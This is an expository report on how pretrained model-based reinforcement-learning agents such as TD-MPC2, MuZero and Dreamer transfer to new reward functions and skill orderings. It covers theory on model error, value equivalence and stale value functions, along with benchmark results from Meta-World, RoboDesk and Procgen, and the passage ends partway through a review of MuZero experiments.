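# How well pretrained model-based reinforcement-learning agents handle new reward functions and new combinations of skills

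## What these agents are and what counts as a new task

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. A model-based agent also learns a world model, which predicts the results of each action, and uses the predictions to choose actions or to practise without acting in the real environment. A model-free agent learns which actions lead to more reward without predicting their consequences.

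World models are attractive because they ought to be reusable. A drawer slides the same way whether the task is to open it or to close it, so an agent that has learned how drawers slide should need only a new objective. But agents pretrained on a fixed set of tasks often fail when the reward is for a different kind of behaviour, or when a task requires familiar skills in an unfamiliar order. A low success rate could mean that the world model is poor, that another learned part is steering the agent towards the old tasks, or that the test changed more than the reward.

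### States, actions and rewards

Researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) defines an MDP by five parts, (S, A, T, R, γ). For a robot arm at a table with a drawer and a block, the states S are the possible arrangements of arm, drawer and block, and the actions A are the movements the arm can make. The dynamics T give the state that follows from each state and action. The reward function R scores each step and so defines the task. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. "Markov" means that, given the current state and action, earlier history doesn't help predict what comes next.

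The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. A good policy maximises the expected return, the discounted sum of the rewards $r_t$ at each step $t$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t$$

T and R are separate entries in the list, so replacing "drawer open" with "drawer closed" in R leaves T unchanged. This separation is the formal basis for expecting an agent to reuse its model of T when R changes, but learned agents keep the two only partly separate.

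### The parts of a pretrained agent

Hansen and colleagues' TD-MPC2 agent has all the components relevant to this report. It plans in a latent space, using a compact internal summary of the scene, and never predicts images or raw sensor readings.

| Part | What it computes | Does it depend on the reward function? |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | The internal state z, from an observation | Not by definition, but reward errors shape it during training |
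| Dynamics | The next z, from the current z and an action | Not by definition, but reward errors shape it during training |
| Reward predictor | The reward for a step | Yes |
| Value function | The total discounted reward from here on | Yes, and on one way of behaving |
| Policy prior | A promising action at z | Yes, because it learns from the value function |
| Planner | The best-scoring action sequence | Only through the rewards and values that it adds up |

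Strictly speaking, the world model is only the encoder and the dynamics. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same boundary, noting that a reward model or value function estimates how useful a situation is, which alone doesn't model how the world changes. Others use the term more loosely. Hansen and colleagues include reward and value prediction in the "world model", so a claim that a "world model" transferred to a new task can mean that an old value function was transferred too.

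The planner works by guided guessing. At every time step it draws many candidate sequences of actions from a bell-curve distribution, adds some candidates from the policy prior, and runs each one through the dynamics. It then scores a sequence $a_0, \dots, a_H$ by

$$\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h \hat{R}(z_h,a_h)\;+\;\gamma^H \hat{Q}(z_H,a_H)$$

Here $\hat{R}$ is the reward predictor, $\hat{Q}$ is the value function, and $H$ is the horizon, the number of steps over which the planner sums predicted rewards. The planner shifts its distribution towards the high-scoring action sequences and repeats this for a fixed number of rounds. It then executes only the first action and plans again from the new observation, starting from the previous plan shifted forward by one step.

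The last term accounts for rewards beyond the short planning horizon. Suppose the arm earns reward only once the drawer is open, and the gripper is still some way from the handle. No candidate opens the drawer within H steps, so every predicted reward is zero, and only the value estimate at the end separates moving towards the handle from moving away. If the task then changes to pushing the block off the table, and the planner has perfect dynamics and a perfect reward function for the new task but keeps the old value function, the final term still assigns higher values to states near the drawer handle. It follows from the formula alone that an agent can reach for the wrong object even when its dynamics model and reward function are correct.

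Rewards from the training tasks also shape the encoder and dynamics. Hansen and colleagues train the encoder, dynamics, reward predictor and value function jointly, on a loss with terms for predicting the encoder's own summary of the next observation, the reward and the value. If no training task involved the block, the reward and value terms do little to make the encoder track it, and the remaining term only enforces consistency with whatever the encoder keeps. All five learned parts, including the dynamics, also take a task embedding as input, a learned vector that represents the current task, so someone has to choose an embedding for an unseen task. Hansen and colleagues suggest using that of a similar task or a random vector.

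### Three families of agent

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent whose model consists of three functions. The first turns past observations into a hidden state, the second advances that state by a hypothetical action and predicts the reward, and the third predicts a policy and a value from the state. MuZero then picks a move using Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible futures and spends most effort on the promising branches. It ran 800 simulated continuations per search in board games and 50 in Atari games. Training teaches the model to predict policies, values and rewards over five hypothetical steps, but doesn't require the hidden state to match the true state of the environment. Such a model is value-equivalent, meaning it is good enough to plan with for the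 rewards it was trained on, but not necessarily for others. Later variants add a self-supervised loss, which also trains the model to predict future observations or its own future internal states.

Agents in the TD-MPC family, which includes TD-MPC2, plan over short action sequences and suit continuous movements such as those of a robot arm. The name combines temporal-difference learning, which trains the value function, with model predictive control, which means planning a short way ahead and replanning at every step. Hansen and colleagues trained the largest version of TD-MPC2, with 317 million parameters, on 80 tasks at once, using 545 million transitions recorded from 240 single-task agents. The recordings ranged from random to expert behaviour, but all of them came from agents that were learning one of the training tasks.

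Dreamer trains its policy inside the world model and acts without planning. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, whose world model learns to reconstruct its observations and predict rewards. An actor (the policy) and a critic (the value function) then learn from imagined trajectories, which are sequences of internal states that the world model generates without contact with the environment. Each trajectory runs for 16 steps, with a discount factor of γ = 0.997. If the reward were the same at every step, those 16 steps would supply under 5% of the total return, and the critic's estimate would have to supply the rest.

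Dreamer chooses actions by sampling from its actor, without lookahead, so a new reward function doesn't change its behavior until the actor and critic are retrained. This retraining can use largely imagined experience because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, the policy doesn't need the real environment for every update. Dreamer's internal states may also encode less information about the old tasks. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), which introduced the second version, holds the world model fixed while the actor and critic learn, so their errors don't update it. In TD-MPC2 and MuZero, by contrast, value errors help train the encoder and dynamics. Dreamer still trains its reward predictor together with its world model, so its internal states are not fully separated from the old tasks.

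### Five kinds of novelty

Suppose the arm has trained on three tasks: opening the drawer, pushing the block to a marked spot, and lifting the block. At least five different tests could follow.

- New appearance: the drawer is red instead of grey, or the light comes from the other side.
- New goal position: the marked spot for the block has moved ten centimetres to the left.
- New reward on the same objects: close the drawer, or push the block off the table.
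- New reward with new objects: pull a lever that was never on the table before.
- New order of known skills: open the drawer, then lift the block and put it inside. The arm must begin the second skill wherever the first one left it.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) distinguished procedural generalisation from task generalisation, which they define as success on unseen reward functions within the same environment. Changes of appearance or goal position test procedural generalisation, where the logic of the reward stays the same. The evidence on reuse comes from the other three kinds of change.

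The line between a new goal position and a new task is blurry, because moving the marked spot changes where the arm earns its reward and so, strictly speaking, changes the reward function. Anand and colleagues mention new goal locations under procedural generalisation in their introduction, but their formal definition of task generalisation includes goal location as a way to vary the reward. The practical reason to treat goal positions separately is that an agent trained on many of them can interpolate between them, whereas no similar interpolation helps it get from opening something to pulling a lever.

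Researchers use "novel task" for all of these. Part of the confusion comes from the formalism. In *Meta-World*, Yu, Quillen and colleagues treat each task as a whole MDP, and tasks can differ in any component, so a shifted target and an unfamiliar machine both count. They criticize earlier work on meta-learning (training an agent to adapt quickly to further tasks) for treating different running speeds of one simulated robot as separate tasks. *Transformers are Meta-Reinforcement Learners* (2022) still counts target velocities as tasks. At the other end of the range, *Combining Behaviors with the Successor Features Keyboard* (2023) builds its transfer tasks by joining training tasks with "and", such as placing a boat near a book and a bus near a block, and gives reward only once every part is complete.

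A task with a new name may not require new behaviour, either. Yu and colleagues point out that closing a drawer and pushing a block can be nearly the same task for some starting positions. If one of them is held out of training as a test, an agent that succeeds on it may only be repeating a movement it has already learned.

### The test beds

Meta-World supplies much of the simulated evidence. It has 50 tasks for one simulated Sawyer arm at a table, all with the same observation and action formats. Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions*, the benchmark's current documentation, describes three splits for testing generalisation. ML-1 varies only the goal or object position within a single task, and the documentation puts "tasks" in quotation marks when it refers to 50 such positions. ML-10 trains on ten tasks and ML-45 on 45, and each holds out five others. The designers chose training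 tasks with some structural similarity to the held-out ones. Yu and colleagues also built each original reward function from components for reaching, grasping and placing, or a subset of them, so a held-out reward is new but related by design to the training rewards.

Some of ML-10's held-out tasks involve new objects, which complicates every result on the benchmark. *Black Box Meta-Learning Intrinsic Rewards* (2024) lists the five tasks as closing a door, opening a drawer, placing a puck on a shelf, sweeping a puck into a hole and pulling a lever. Training already included opening the door and closing the drawer, so the door and drawer tests change little besides the reward. The lever and the shelf are new. An average over the five tasks mixes both cases, and a familiar object doesn't guarantee success. For one model-free method, *Evaluating Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning on MetaWorld ML10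 Benchmark* (2025) reports 42% success on closing the door, only 4% on opening the drawer and 0% on pulling the lever.

Results on ML-45 are harder to interpret. *A Large Recurrent Action Model* (2024) lists its held-out tasks as bin-picking, box-close, door-lock, door-unlock and hand-insert, and none of the training tasks it lists names a bin, a box or a lock. An agent that fails to lock the door may have misjudged what is rewarded, or it may not have learned how a lock turns. Anand and colleagues, whose definition of task generalisation assumes unchanged dynamics, considered the benchmark an approximate fit because its tasks involve the same types of objects. Walker, Vértes and colleagues, a team with several of the same members, later classed ML-10 as out of distribution because of its unseen objects, in *Investigating the role of model-based learning in exploration and transfer* (2023).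 The later classification seems right, so a failure on Meta-World's held-out tasks could come from the new reward or the new dynamics, and the success rate doesn't show which.

Results from two Meta-World papers can be compared reliably only if both used the same version of the benchmark's reward functions. McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) found in *Meta-World+* that the maintainers had overwritten the original reward functions with an incompatible set. The reward for completing the pick-and-place task peaked at around 1,200 in the old version and at 10 in the new one. In the *Meta-World+* reruns, one multi-task method, PaCo, succeeded 26% of the time on ten tasks under the old rewards and 74% under the new.

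*RoboDesk* (Kannan, Hafner and colleagues, 2021) puts nine tasks in a single desktop scene with a drawer, a sliding door, blocks, a ball and a button. The tasks include pulling the drawer open, pushing a flat block into a bin and lifting the ball. Walker and colleagues let their agents explore this scene without any task reward and then trained them on each task separately, so only the reward differed between the two phases. An unfamiliar object therefore can't explain a failure, but the agent may still have had too little experience with a familiar one, for example if it never got a firm grip on the ball while exploring.

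The last two benchmarks are Crafter and Procgen. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game, similar to Minecraft, that generates a new map for every episode. It has 22 achievements, such as gathering resources and building tools, and some depend on others, so an agent has to combine skills in a workable order. Walker and colleagues report the geometric mean of success rates, which gives more credit for unlocking a difficult achievement than for repeating easy ones. Procgen is a suite of 16 Atari-like games with generated levels. Anand and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 500 or unlimited levels of each game and tested them on unseen levels. The scoring rules stay the same, so Procgen measures procedural generalisation, and this report uses it mainly as a contrast.

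### Zero-shot and fine-tuned tests

A zero-shot test allows no further training on the new task, but the agent still needs some way to know what the task is. In ML-10 and ML-45, it gets no task label and must identify the task from experience. Papers differ on whether the agent sees the goal coordinates. McLean and colleagues describe them as blanked out in meta-learning tests, while *METTA* (2026) includes them for ML-10 and ML-45 and calls this the standard convention. Some zero-shot failures may therefore come from agents that could have done the task but had no way to identify it.

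Fine-tuning gives the agent further training, with the new reward, before the test. Hansen and colleagues allowed 20,000 environment steps, or 100 Meta-World episodes, while Anand and colleagues allowed 10 million. With so many steps, an agent may learn much of the task from scratch, so its success rate shows little about the benefit of pretraining unless it is compared with that of an agent trained from random weights for the same number of steps.

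Fine-tuning makes it easier to study what each part of a pretrained agent contributes. Walker and colleagues reset individual parts, such as the dynamics or the policy prior, and measured how much more slowly the rest learned. They argue that resetting any part in a zero-shot test would ruin performance without showing what that part had contributed.

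## What theory says about reusing a world model for a new reward

In the ideal case, a world model transfers perfectly. An agent that knows the exact dynamics and the new reward function, and can search far enough ahead, can work out the best behaviour for any task without further practice. Real agents depart from this ideal in four ways, and any one of them can make transfer fail:

- Wrong predictions: the new task leads to states where the world model is inaccurate. The arm has opened drawers many times but has never pushed a block near the edge of the table.
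- Dropped information: the model's internal state leaves out something that the new reward depends on, such as the position of the block.
- Outdated values and priors: the planner still relies on a value function or policy prior that the agent learned for the old rewards.
- Unknown reward: the agent can't tell what the new task pays for.

A failed test looks much the same in all four cases, but the remedies differ. For example, more exploration can correct wrong predictions, but it won't help a robot arm that keeps reaching for the drawer handle because it still uses its old value function.

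### What a small prediction error can cost

A result known as the simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value in the model can stray from its value in the real environment. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1. They measure transition error in the L1 norm: for each state, add up the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of every possible next state. If this sum never exceeds $\epsilon_T$ under any policy, and predicted rewards are never off by more than $\epsilon_R$, then for every state and every policy

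$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the true value and $\hat V$ is the value according to the model.

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. If the model predicts rewards perfectly but puts 1% of the probability on the wrong next state, it removes 0.01 from one state and adds 0.01 to another, so $\epsilon_T$ = 0.02. The bound is then 0.99 × 0.02 / (2 × 0.01²) = 99, which guarantees almost nothing because the value can't exceed 100.

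The lemma is too pessimistic, because it lets the model misplace a fresh 1% at every step, even once the running total exceeds all the probability there is. By tracking how much probability is still in the right place, Lobel and Parr derive a bound that no analysis can tighten further:

$$|V-\hat V|\;\le\;\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\epsilon_R+\gamma m}{(1-\gamma)\,(1-\gamma+\gamma m)}$$

Here $m$, which is half of $\epsilon_T$, is the share of probability that the model misplaces at each step. With perfect reward predictions, the two bounds compare as follows:

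| Probability misplaced per step | Original bound (γ = 0.99) | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 99 | 49.7 |
| 5% | 495 | 83.2 |

A two-state environment reaches the tight bound. In the real environment, the agent stays in the first state forever and collects a reward of 1 per step, for a discounted total of 100. The model wrongly includes a 1% chance per step of moving to the second state, which gives no reward and has no exit. This 1% error lowers the predicted total to about 50.3.

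An agent that plans with the model can lose up to twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy and overvalue the one the agent picks instead. Errors in predicting a known reward matter much less. A reward predictor that is off by 0.01 at every step changes the predicted total by at most 1.

The transition term doesn't depend on the reward function, so a model with a tiny error in every state would serve any new task, provided the agent knew the reward. But at γ = 0.99 the required accuracy is hard to meet, and a better proof won't relax it. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) concludes that improvements have to come from the model's training objective instead.

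### Accuracy where the new task leads

The simulation lemma assumes a small error in every state, but training measures the error only on the data the agent collected. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version of the lemma whose bound has one term for the model's error on the training data and another for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the policy that collected the data. Further training on the same data can shrink only the first term. A new reward enlarges the second because it requires different behaviour.

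Suppose the block is near the table's edge in one training step out of 1,000, and the model is always wrong there and always right elsewhere. Its error rate on the training data is 0.1%. If the new task is to push the block off the table, the arm might spend a third of its steps near the edge, and the model's error rate would then be 33%. A model can also be very inaccurate in places that the new task never visits without harming the result.

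*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) answers the question of which states an agent should visit before it knows the reward, for environments with a finite number of states S and actions A, and episodes of H steps. Here H is the length of the whole episode, not the planner's short horizon. The agent first explores without any reward. It then receives a reward function, possibly one that an adversary chose, and must compute a policy from its recorded data alone.

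Their algorithm works in four steps:

1. For each state and each time step, invent a reward that pays only for being in that state at that time, and learn policies that collect it.
2. Replay a random mixture of these policies and record what happens.
3. Estimate each transition probability by counting.
4. When the real reward function arrives, plan with the estimated probabilities.

The agent can't learn much about states that are almost impossible to reach, but it doesn't need to. If no policy reaches a state with probability above one in a million, that state contributes almost nothing to any policy's return. Jin and colleagues therefore require good coverage only of "significant" states, those that some policy reaches with at least a set probability. With enough data, the estimated model then gives any policy's average value over starting states to within ε under any reward function, which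 is accurate enough for near-optimal planning.

Ignoring constants, logarithms and lower-order terms, the number of exploration episodes this takes is at most

$$\frac{H^5S^2A}{\epsilon^2}$$

They also prove that any algorithm needs at least on the order of $H^2S^2A/\epsilon^2$ episodes. Learning to do well on one known reward takes about $H^2SA/\epsilon^2$, so preparing for every reward takes about S times as many. In an environment with 10,000 states, that is roughly 10,000 times as much exploration. The lower-bound proof suggests that the gap comes from how much the agent must learn about each action. With one known reward, it only needs to know how good the action's results are on average, which is a single number. To prepare for any reward, it needs the probability of every possible next state.

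*Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) improved on the upper bound with a simpler algorithm that directly reduces the error in estimated values for all policies and rewards. It also cites a method for a class of linear problems in which the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of features instead of the number of states. Robots need some alternative to counting states, because there are far too many possible camera images to visit one by one. The exact counts are therefore of little use for predicting how much exploration a neural network needs when it generalises between similar states.

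The coverage requirement still applies. Hansen and colleagues trained TD-MPC2 on recordings of agents learning the training tasks, so the data may include little that those tasks didn't require. Jin and colleagues left open whether preparing for a limited set of rewards, fixed in advance but hidden during exploration, would avoid the extra factor of S. This setting is arguably closer to what a robot's designers need, because they rarely care about every conceivable reward.

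### Information that training allows the model to drop

Even perfect coverage doesn't help if the model discards what it sees. The formal idea behind this is value equivalence, which Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the Bellman operator, which turns a guess $v$ about future reward into a one-step-better guess for a policy π:

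$$\mathcal{T}_\pi[v](s)=\mathbb{E}\left[r(s,A)+\gamma\,v(S')\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that π picks in state $s$, and $S'$ is the next state. Two models are value equivalent with respect to a set of policies and a set of functions if this operator gives the same result in both models for every policy and function in those sets. A value-equivalent model can be wrong about anything that doesn't affect these results.

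In a small example, a robot arm works with a drawer and a block. The drawer is open or closed, and the block is on the left of the table, on the right, or inside the drawer, which gives 2 × 3 = 6 states. The block never obstructs the drawer. In each step, the arm can open or close the drawer or move the block to any position, but the drawer must be open for the block to go in or out. The training reward is 1 for each step that begins with the drawer open and 0 otherwise. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the best policy has a value of 100 starting with the drawer open and 99 starting with it closed.

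| Drawer | Block | Best value in training | Internal state | New reward: block in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Left | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Open | Right | 100 | 1 | 0 |
| Open | In drawer | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Closed | Left | 99 | 2 | 0 |
| Closed | Right | 99 | 2 | 0 |
| Closed | In drawer | 99 | 2 | 1 |

A model with two internal states, "open" and "closed", predicts every training reward correctly. It also gives the right value for every policy that depends only on whether the drawer is open, including the best one. Training on rewards and values therefore does not penalise it.

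If the task changes to "put the block in the drawer", the new reward is 0 in two of the three states that the model represents as "open" and 1 in the third, so no reward predictor that reads the internal state can be right about all three. Moving the block doesn't change the model's internal state, so the planner can't distinguish a useful move from a useless one. Giving the agent the exact formula for the new reward wouldn't help either, because the formula requires the block's position as an input.

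In *Proper Value Equivalence*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) call a model properly value equivalent if it gives the correct value function for each policy in a given set. They prove that when the state has two parts and those values depend on only one, the model may assign any dynamics to the other. They also prove that a model with correct values for all policies is always good enough to find the best policy. The reward function is part of the model's definition, so this proof does not cover planning for a new reward.

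The 2021 paper shows that, under mild assumptions, MuZero's training loss is an upper bound on the error in proper value equivalence. The loss therefore doesn't require MuZero to keep track of the block's position, though a network may happen to do so. An additional training objective, such as Dreamer's reconstruction of its observations, encourages an agent to retain the position.

Training on more rewards can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues show that the set of value-equivalent models shrinks as one adds policies and functions, and that with enough of them only the true model remains. Adding a function helps only if it isn't a weighted sum of the functions already included. In the drawer example, fully determining a model of all six states takes six independent functions. Every function that depends only on the drawer is a combination of the same two, so adding more drawer tasks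 would teach the model nothing about the block.

In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) work out how many training rewards are enough to determine the dynamics. For deterministic environments, their argument amounts to giving each state a signature. For every training reward, the signature lists the reward the agent receives on arriving in the state plus the discounted value from there on. The agent's value estimates for an action reveal the signature of the state the action leads to. If no two states share a signature, anyone who knows the agent's values, policies and rewards can recover the true dynamics.

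Under the drawer reward, the three block positions have the same signature. A second reward for having the block in the drawer separates that position from the others, but left and right are still indistinguishable because both are one move from the drawer. A reward that favours left over right would separate those two. In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a single reward is enough if it avoids such ties. Random transitions are harder because a mixture of outcomes can have the same signature as another outcome, and the theorems then need at least as many rewards as states. These results also assume that the value function receives the full state as input, which is false if the encoder has already discarded information about the block.

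### How an old value function outvotes a new reward

The planner's score has two parts, the rewards over the next H steps and a value estimate for everything afterwards. Suppose the true reward is 1 at every step, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a planning horizon of 3. The model contributes

$$1+0.99+0.99^2\approx 2.97$$

and the value function contributes 0.99³ × 100 ≈ 97.03. So about 97% of the score comes from a part of the agent that is specific to the old reward. The horizon would have to be 69 steps before the two parts were roughly equal.

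The harm depends on how much the old value estimates differ between candidate plans, not only on these shares, because an estimate that is the same for every plan cancels out. Imagine that the new task gives a reward of 1 per step for holding the block, and that the old value function rates states near the block at 0 and states near the drawer at v. A plan that holds the block for three steps scores 2.97. A plan that moves towards the drawer earns nothing under the new reward and scores 0.97v. The agent chooses the drawer plan as soon as v exceeds 3.06, which is small on a scale that runs up to 100, even if it predicts the new reward perfectly.

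Sikchi, Zhou and Held (2020), in *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning*, bound the total loss of a planner of this type:

$$\text{loss}\;\le\;\frac{2}{1-\gamma^H}\left[C(\epsilon_m,H,\gamma)+\frac{\epsilon_p}{2}+\gamma^H\epsilon_v\right]$$

The term $C$ collects the effects of model error $\epsilon_m$, $\epsilon_p$ measures how far the planner falls short of the best-scoring sequence, and $\epsilon_v$ is the largest error in the value function. With a perfect model, a perfect search, γ = 0.99 and H = 3, the loss can be up to about 65 times $\epsilon_v$, compared with 198 times for one step of lookahead, so planning further ahead helps considerably. But with a value error of 1.5, the bound no longer guarantees anything, and a value function for a different task could be wrong by 50 or more.

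Planning further ahead takes more computation, and prediction errors compound with each step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives compounding error as the reason that some methods keep imagined rollouts below about ten steps. Setting the value function to zero is not a general solution either, because nothing then guides the planner toward a new reward that lies beyond its horizon.

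To adapt to a new reward, the agent needs a new policy for the steps after the plan ends, as well as values recalculated under that reward. *DPMPC* (2026) explains that the value at the end of the plan is the expected return from following the policy prior from then on. If the prior still opens drawers, even a perfectly updated value function only measures how much of the new reward the agent would collect by opening drawers, which may be close to zero from almost every state.

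If the policy prior keeps proposing drawer movements, the planner may also miss the best sequence, which increases $\epsilon_p$. But discarding the prior is risky too. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) found that MuZero's prior steers the search towards actions for which its model is more accurate.

Further practice may not correct a bad value estimate quickly. *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) illustrates this with a six-state environment with two end states. The value function overestimates one of them, but a planner that looks one step ahead avoids it, so the agent never collects the experience that would correct the estimate. When the agent later starts from the other side, the error leads it to the worse end state. An agent that followed its value estimates without planning would have gone there at once and corrected them.

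### Why the agent has to know what the task pays for

The calculations so far assume that the planner already has the new reward function. In some tests, including ML-10, the agent has to work out the task from experience. *Task Aware Dreamer for Task Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ying, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analyses what such an agent can achieve if its policy doesn't take past rewards as an input. It compares three kinds of policy on a collection of tasks with the same dynamics but different rewards. The first takes only the current state as input, the second also takes past states and actions, and the third adds past rewards.

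Their first result is that remembering past states and actions gives a policy no advantage if it can't observe rewards. Such a policy behaves identically in every task, because the dynamics are the same and nothing else it sees depends on the task. Its average return therefore equals its return on a single task whose reward is the average of all the rewards. On that task, a policy that looks only at the current state can do as well as one with memory.

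How much this costs depends on how strongly the tasks disagree. Ying and colleagues measure it with Task Distribution Relevance (TDR), which for a state $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{M}\left[\max_a Q^*_M(s,a)\right]-\max_a \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[Q^*_M(s,a)\right]$$

Here $M$ is a task drawn from the collection, and $Q^*_M(s,a)$ is the best return available in that task after taking action $a$ in state $s$. In the first term, the agent chooses the best action for each task separately, while in the second it must choose one action for all of them. If the same action is best in every task, TDR is zero. The name is confusing because a high "relevance" means that the tasks conflict.

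They prove that any policy based only on the current state falls short of the optimum, on average, by at least its average TDR over the states it visits, divided by 1 − γ. Consider two equally likely tasks in an environment with one state. One task gives a reward of 1 per step for pressing a left button, and the other gives the same reward for pressing a right button. With γ = 0.99, pressing the correct button has a value of 100. Pressing the wrong one has a value of 99, since the agent misses one step of reward and can then switch. Each button therefore has an average value of 99.5 across the two tasks, so TDR is 100 − 99.5 = 0.5 and the theorem gives a loss of at least 0.5/0.01 = 50. This bound is exact, because an agent that never sees its reward can get at most 50 on average, compared with the optimal 100.

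An agent that remembers rewards can press the left button once, see whether it gives a reward, and then keep pressing the button that does, for an average of 99.5. Ying and colleagues extend the example to n buttons, only one of which gives a reward in each task. The best policy without reward memory gets 1/n of the optimum, which approaches zero as n grows, while a policy with reward memory can get arbitrarily close to the optimum.

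The experiments fit the theory. One pair of tasks asks a simulated two-legged robot to walk, which requires keeping its body high, and to lie down, which requires keeping it low. Dreamer averaged 450 over the two tasks, while a version that takes past rewards as an input and learns to identify the task averaged 914. On standing and walking, which have a TDR of zero because good walking also counts as standing, the two methods scored 992 and 994. Dreamer had trained on all of these tasks, so its low score on the first pair came from being unable to tell the tasks apart.

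Remembering rewards helps only if they arrive early enough. Ying and colleagues describe tasks that give no reward until the final decision, where each task rewards a different action. The agent's observations up to that point are the same in every task, so without extra information or further training, no policy can succeed in more than one of them. An agent with a perfect world model can therefore fail a zero-shot test that has sparse rewards and no task description. A planner that receives the reward function as an input doesn't have this problem, and the theorems don't apply to it.

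### Success on many goals implies a world model, but not the reverse

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that successful transfer implies a good world model, under a demanding definition of success. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "reach state 3, then state 7", or a choice between such sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The proof assumes an agent with bounded regret, meaning that on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. It also assumes that the environment is finite and fully observed, and that every state can be reached from every other.

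From the behaviour of such an agent, their algorithm recovers an estimate $\hat P$ of each transition probability $P$, with an error of at most

$$|\hat P-P|\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition that happens half of the time, a perfect agent at depth 51 gives an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks faster, as δ/√n plus 1/n. Depth matters because the algorithm gives the agent goals it can meet in either of two ways and records which way it chooses. If an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices reveal nothing about transition probabilities, and Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal without having learned any.

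They also tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Requiring an agent to be competent on every goal is unrealistic. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that for any permitted failure rate below 100%, a suboptimal agent whose policy depends only on the current state and goal will exceed that rate on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead set a separate requirement for each transition, using goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition.

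Suppose pulling the handle opens the drawer 72% of the time. In the test, the agent chooses between getting exactly r successes in 9 pulls and getting exactly r + 1, for each r. A perfect agent prefers 7 successes to either 6 or 8. The switch at 7 gives an estimated success rate of (7 + 0.5)/10 = 0.75. For a perfect agent and n pulls, the error of this method is at most 1/(2(n + 1)), which is 0.05 here. The general bound of Richens and colleagues gives 0.22 for the same number of pulls.

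With imperfect agents, the error in the transition-by-transition method scales as 1/n plus a term proportional to δ, which greater depth doesn't remove. At δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the bound never drops below about 0.03. The main advance is the weaker assumption. An agent that reliably opens drawers can have an accurate model of drawers and a useless model of blocks, and the theorem certifies only the part that the agent has demonstrated. Lu and colleagues also show that a model reconstructed from the agent's behaviour must differ from the real dynamics outside the certified transitions.

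None of this implies that an agent with an accurate world model will succeed at new goals. An agent could store a perfect table of transition probabilities and still act at random. More realistically, the arm with a perfect dynamics model and an old value function still reaches for the drawer, and the agent with two buttons can predict exactly what each button does without being able to predict which one gives reward. Richens and colleagues similarly note that their theorem shows that the agent's policy encodes a model, but not that the agent plans with it. An accurate model contains what an ideal planner would need for any well-defined goal, but the agent also needs information about the goal and a planner that can use the model.

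Letcher and colleagues showed that much of an agent's knowledge can go unused. They trained a model-free agent on only four position goals in Reacher, a simulated two-joint arm, and extracted a world model from its value estimates. New policies trained entirely inside that model were close to optimal at reaching target velocities, a kind of goal the original agent was never trained on.

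## Experiments that train on a fixed set of tasks and test on held-out ones

Most researchers measure transfer more directly than Letcher and colleagues did. They train an agent on a fixed set of tasks, then record how often it succeeds on a few held-out tasks. The gap is the drop in its success rate from the training tasks to the held-out ones.

### MuZero and its model-free twin

Anand and colleagues ran what was probably the first controlled test of this kind. To help isolate the effect of the world model, they compared MuZero with a Q-learning agent, which estimates the return from each action and usually takes the one with the highest estimate. The two agents shared their code, network architecture and method of replaying past experience. The main differences were that the Q-learning agent trained on a different loss and acted without searching through possible futures.

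They also trained versions of MuZero with one of three self-supervised losses. Reconstruction trains the model to reproduce the image it received. A contrastive loss trains it to distinguish the true future observation from unrelated ones, and a self-predictive loss trains it to predict its own future internal states. All three should make a value-equivalent model less likely to drop information that the current rewards don't require.

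On Procgen, each agent trained on 500 levels per game for 30 million frames and then played new levels. Q-learning averaged 0.36 and MuZero 0.50, on a scale from 0 for a game's minimum score to 1 for its maximum. A Q-learning agent that learned to predict five steps ahead, but didn't plan, reached 0.45. Learning a model therefore seems to have helped mainly by improving the network's internal representation, with a smaller gain from planning. Self-supervision raised MuZero's score further, to 0.57 with reconstruction, 0.63 with the contrastive loss and 0.64 with the self-predictive loss. Results differed widely between games. The contrastive loss raised the score on Plunder from 0.17 to 0.94, but lowered it on Dodgeball from 0.77 to 0.29.

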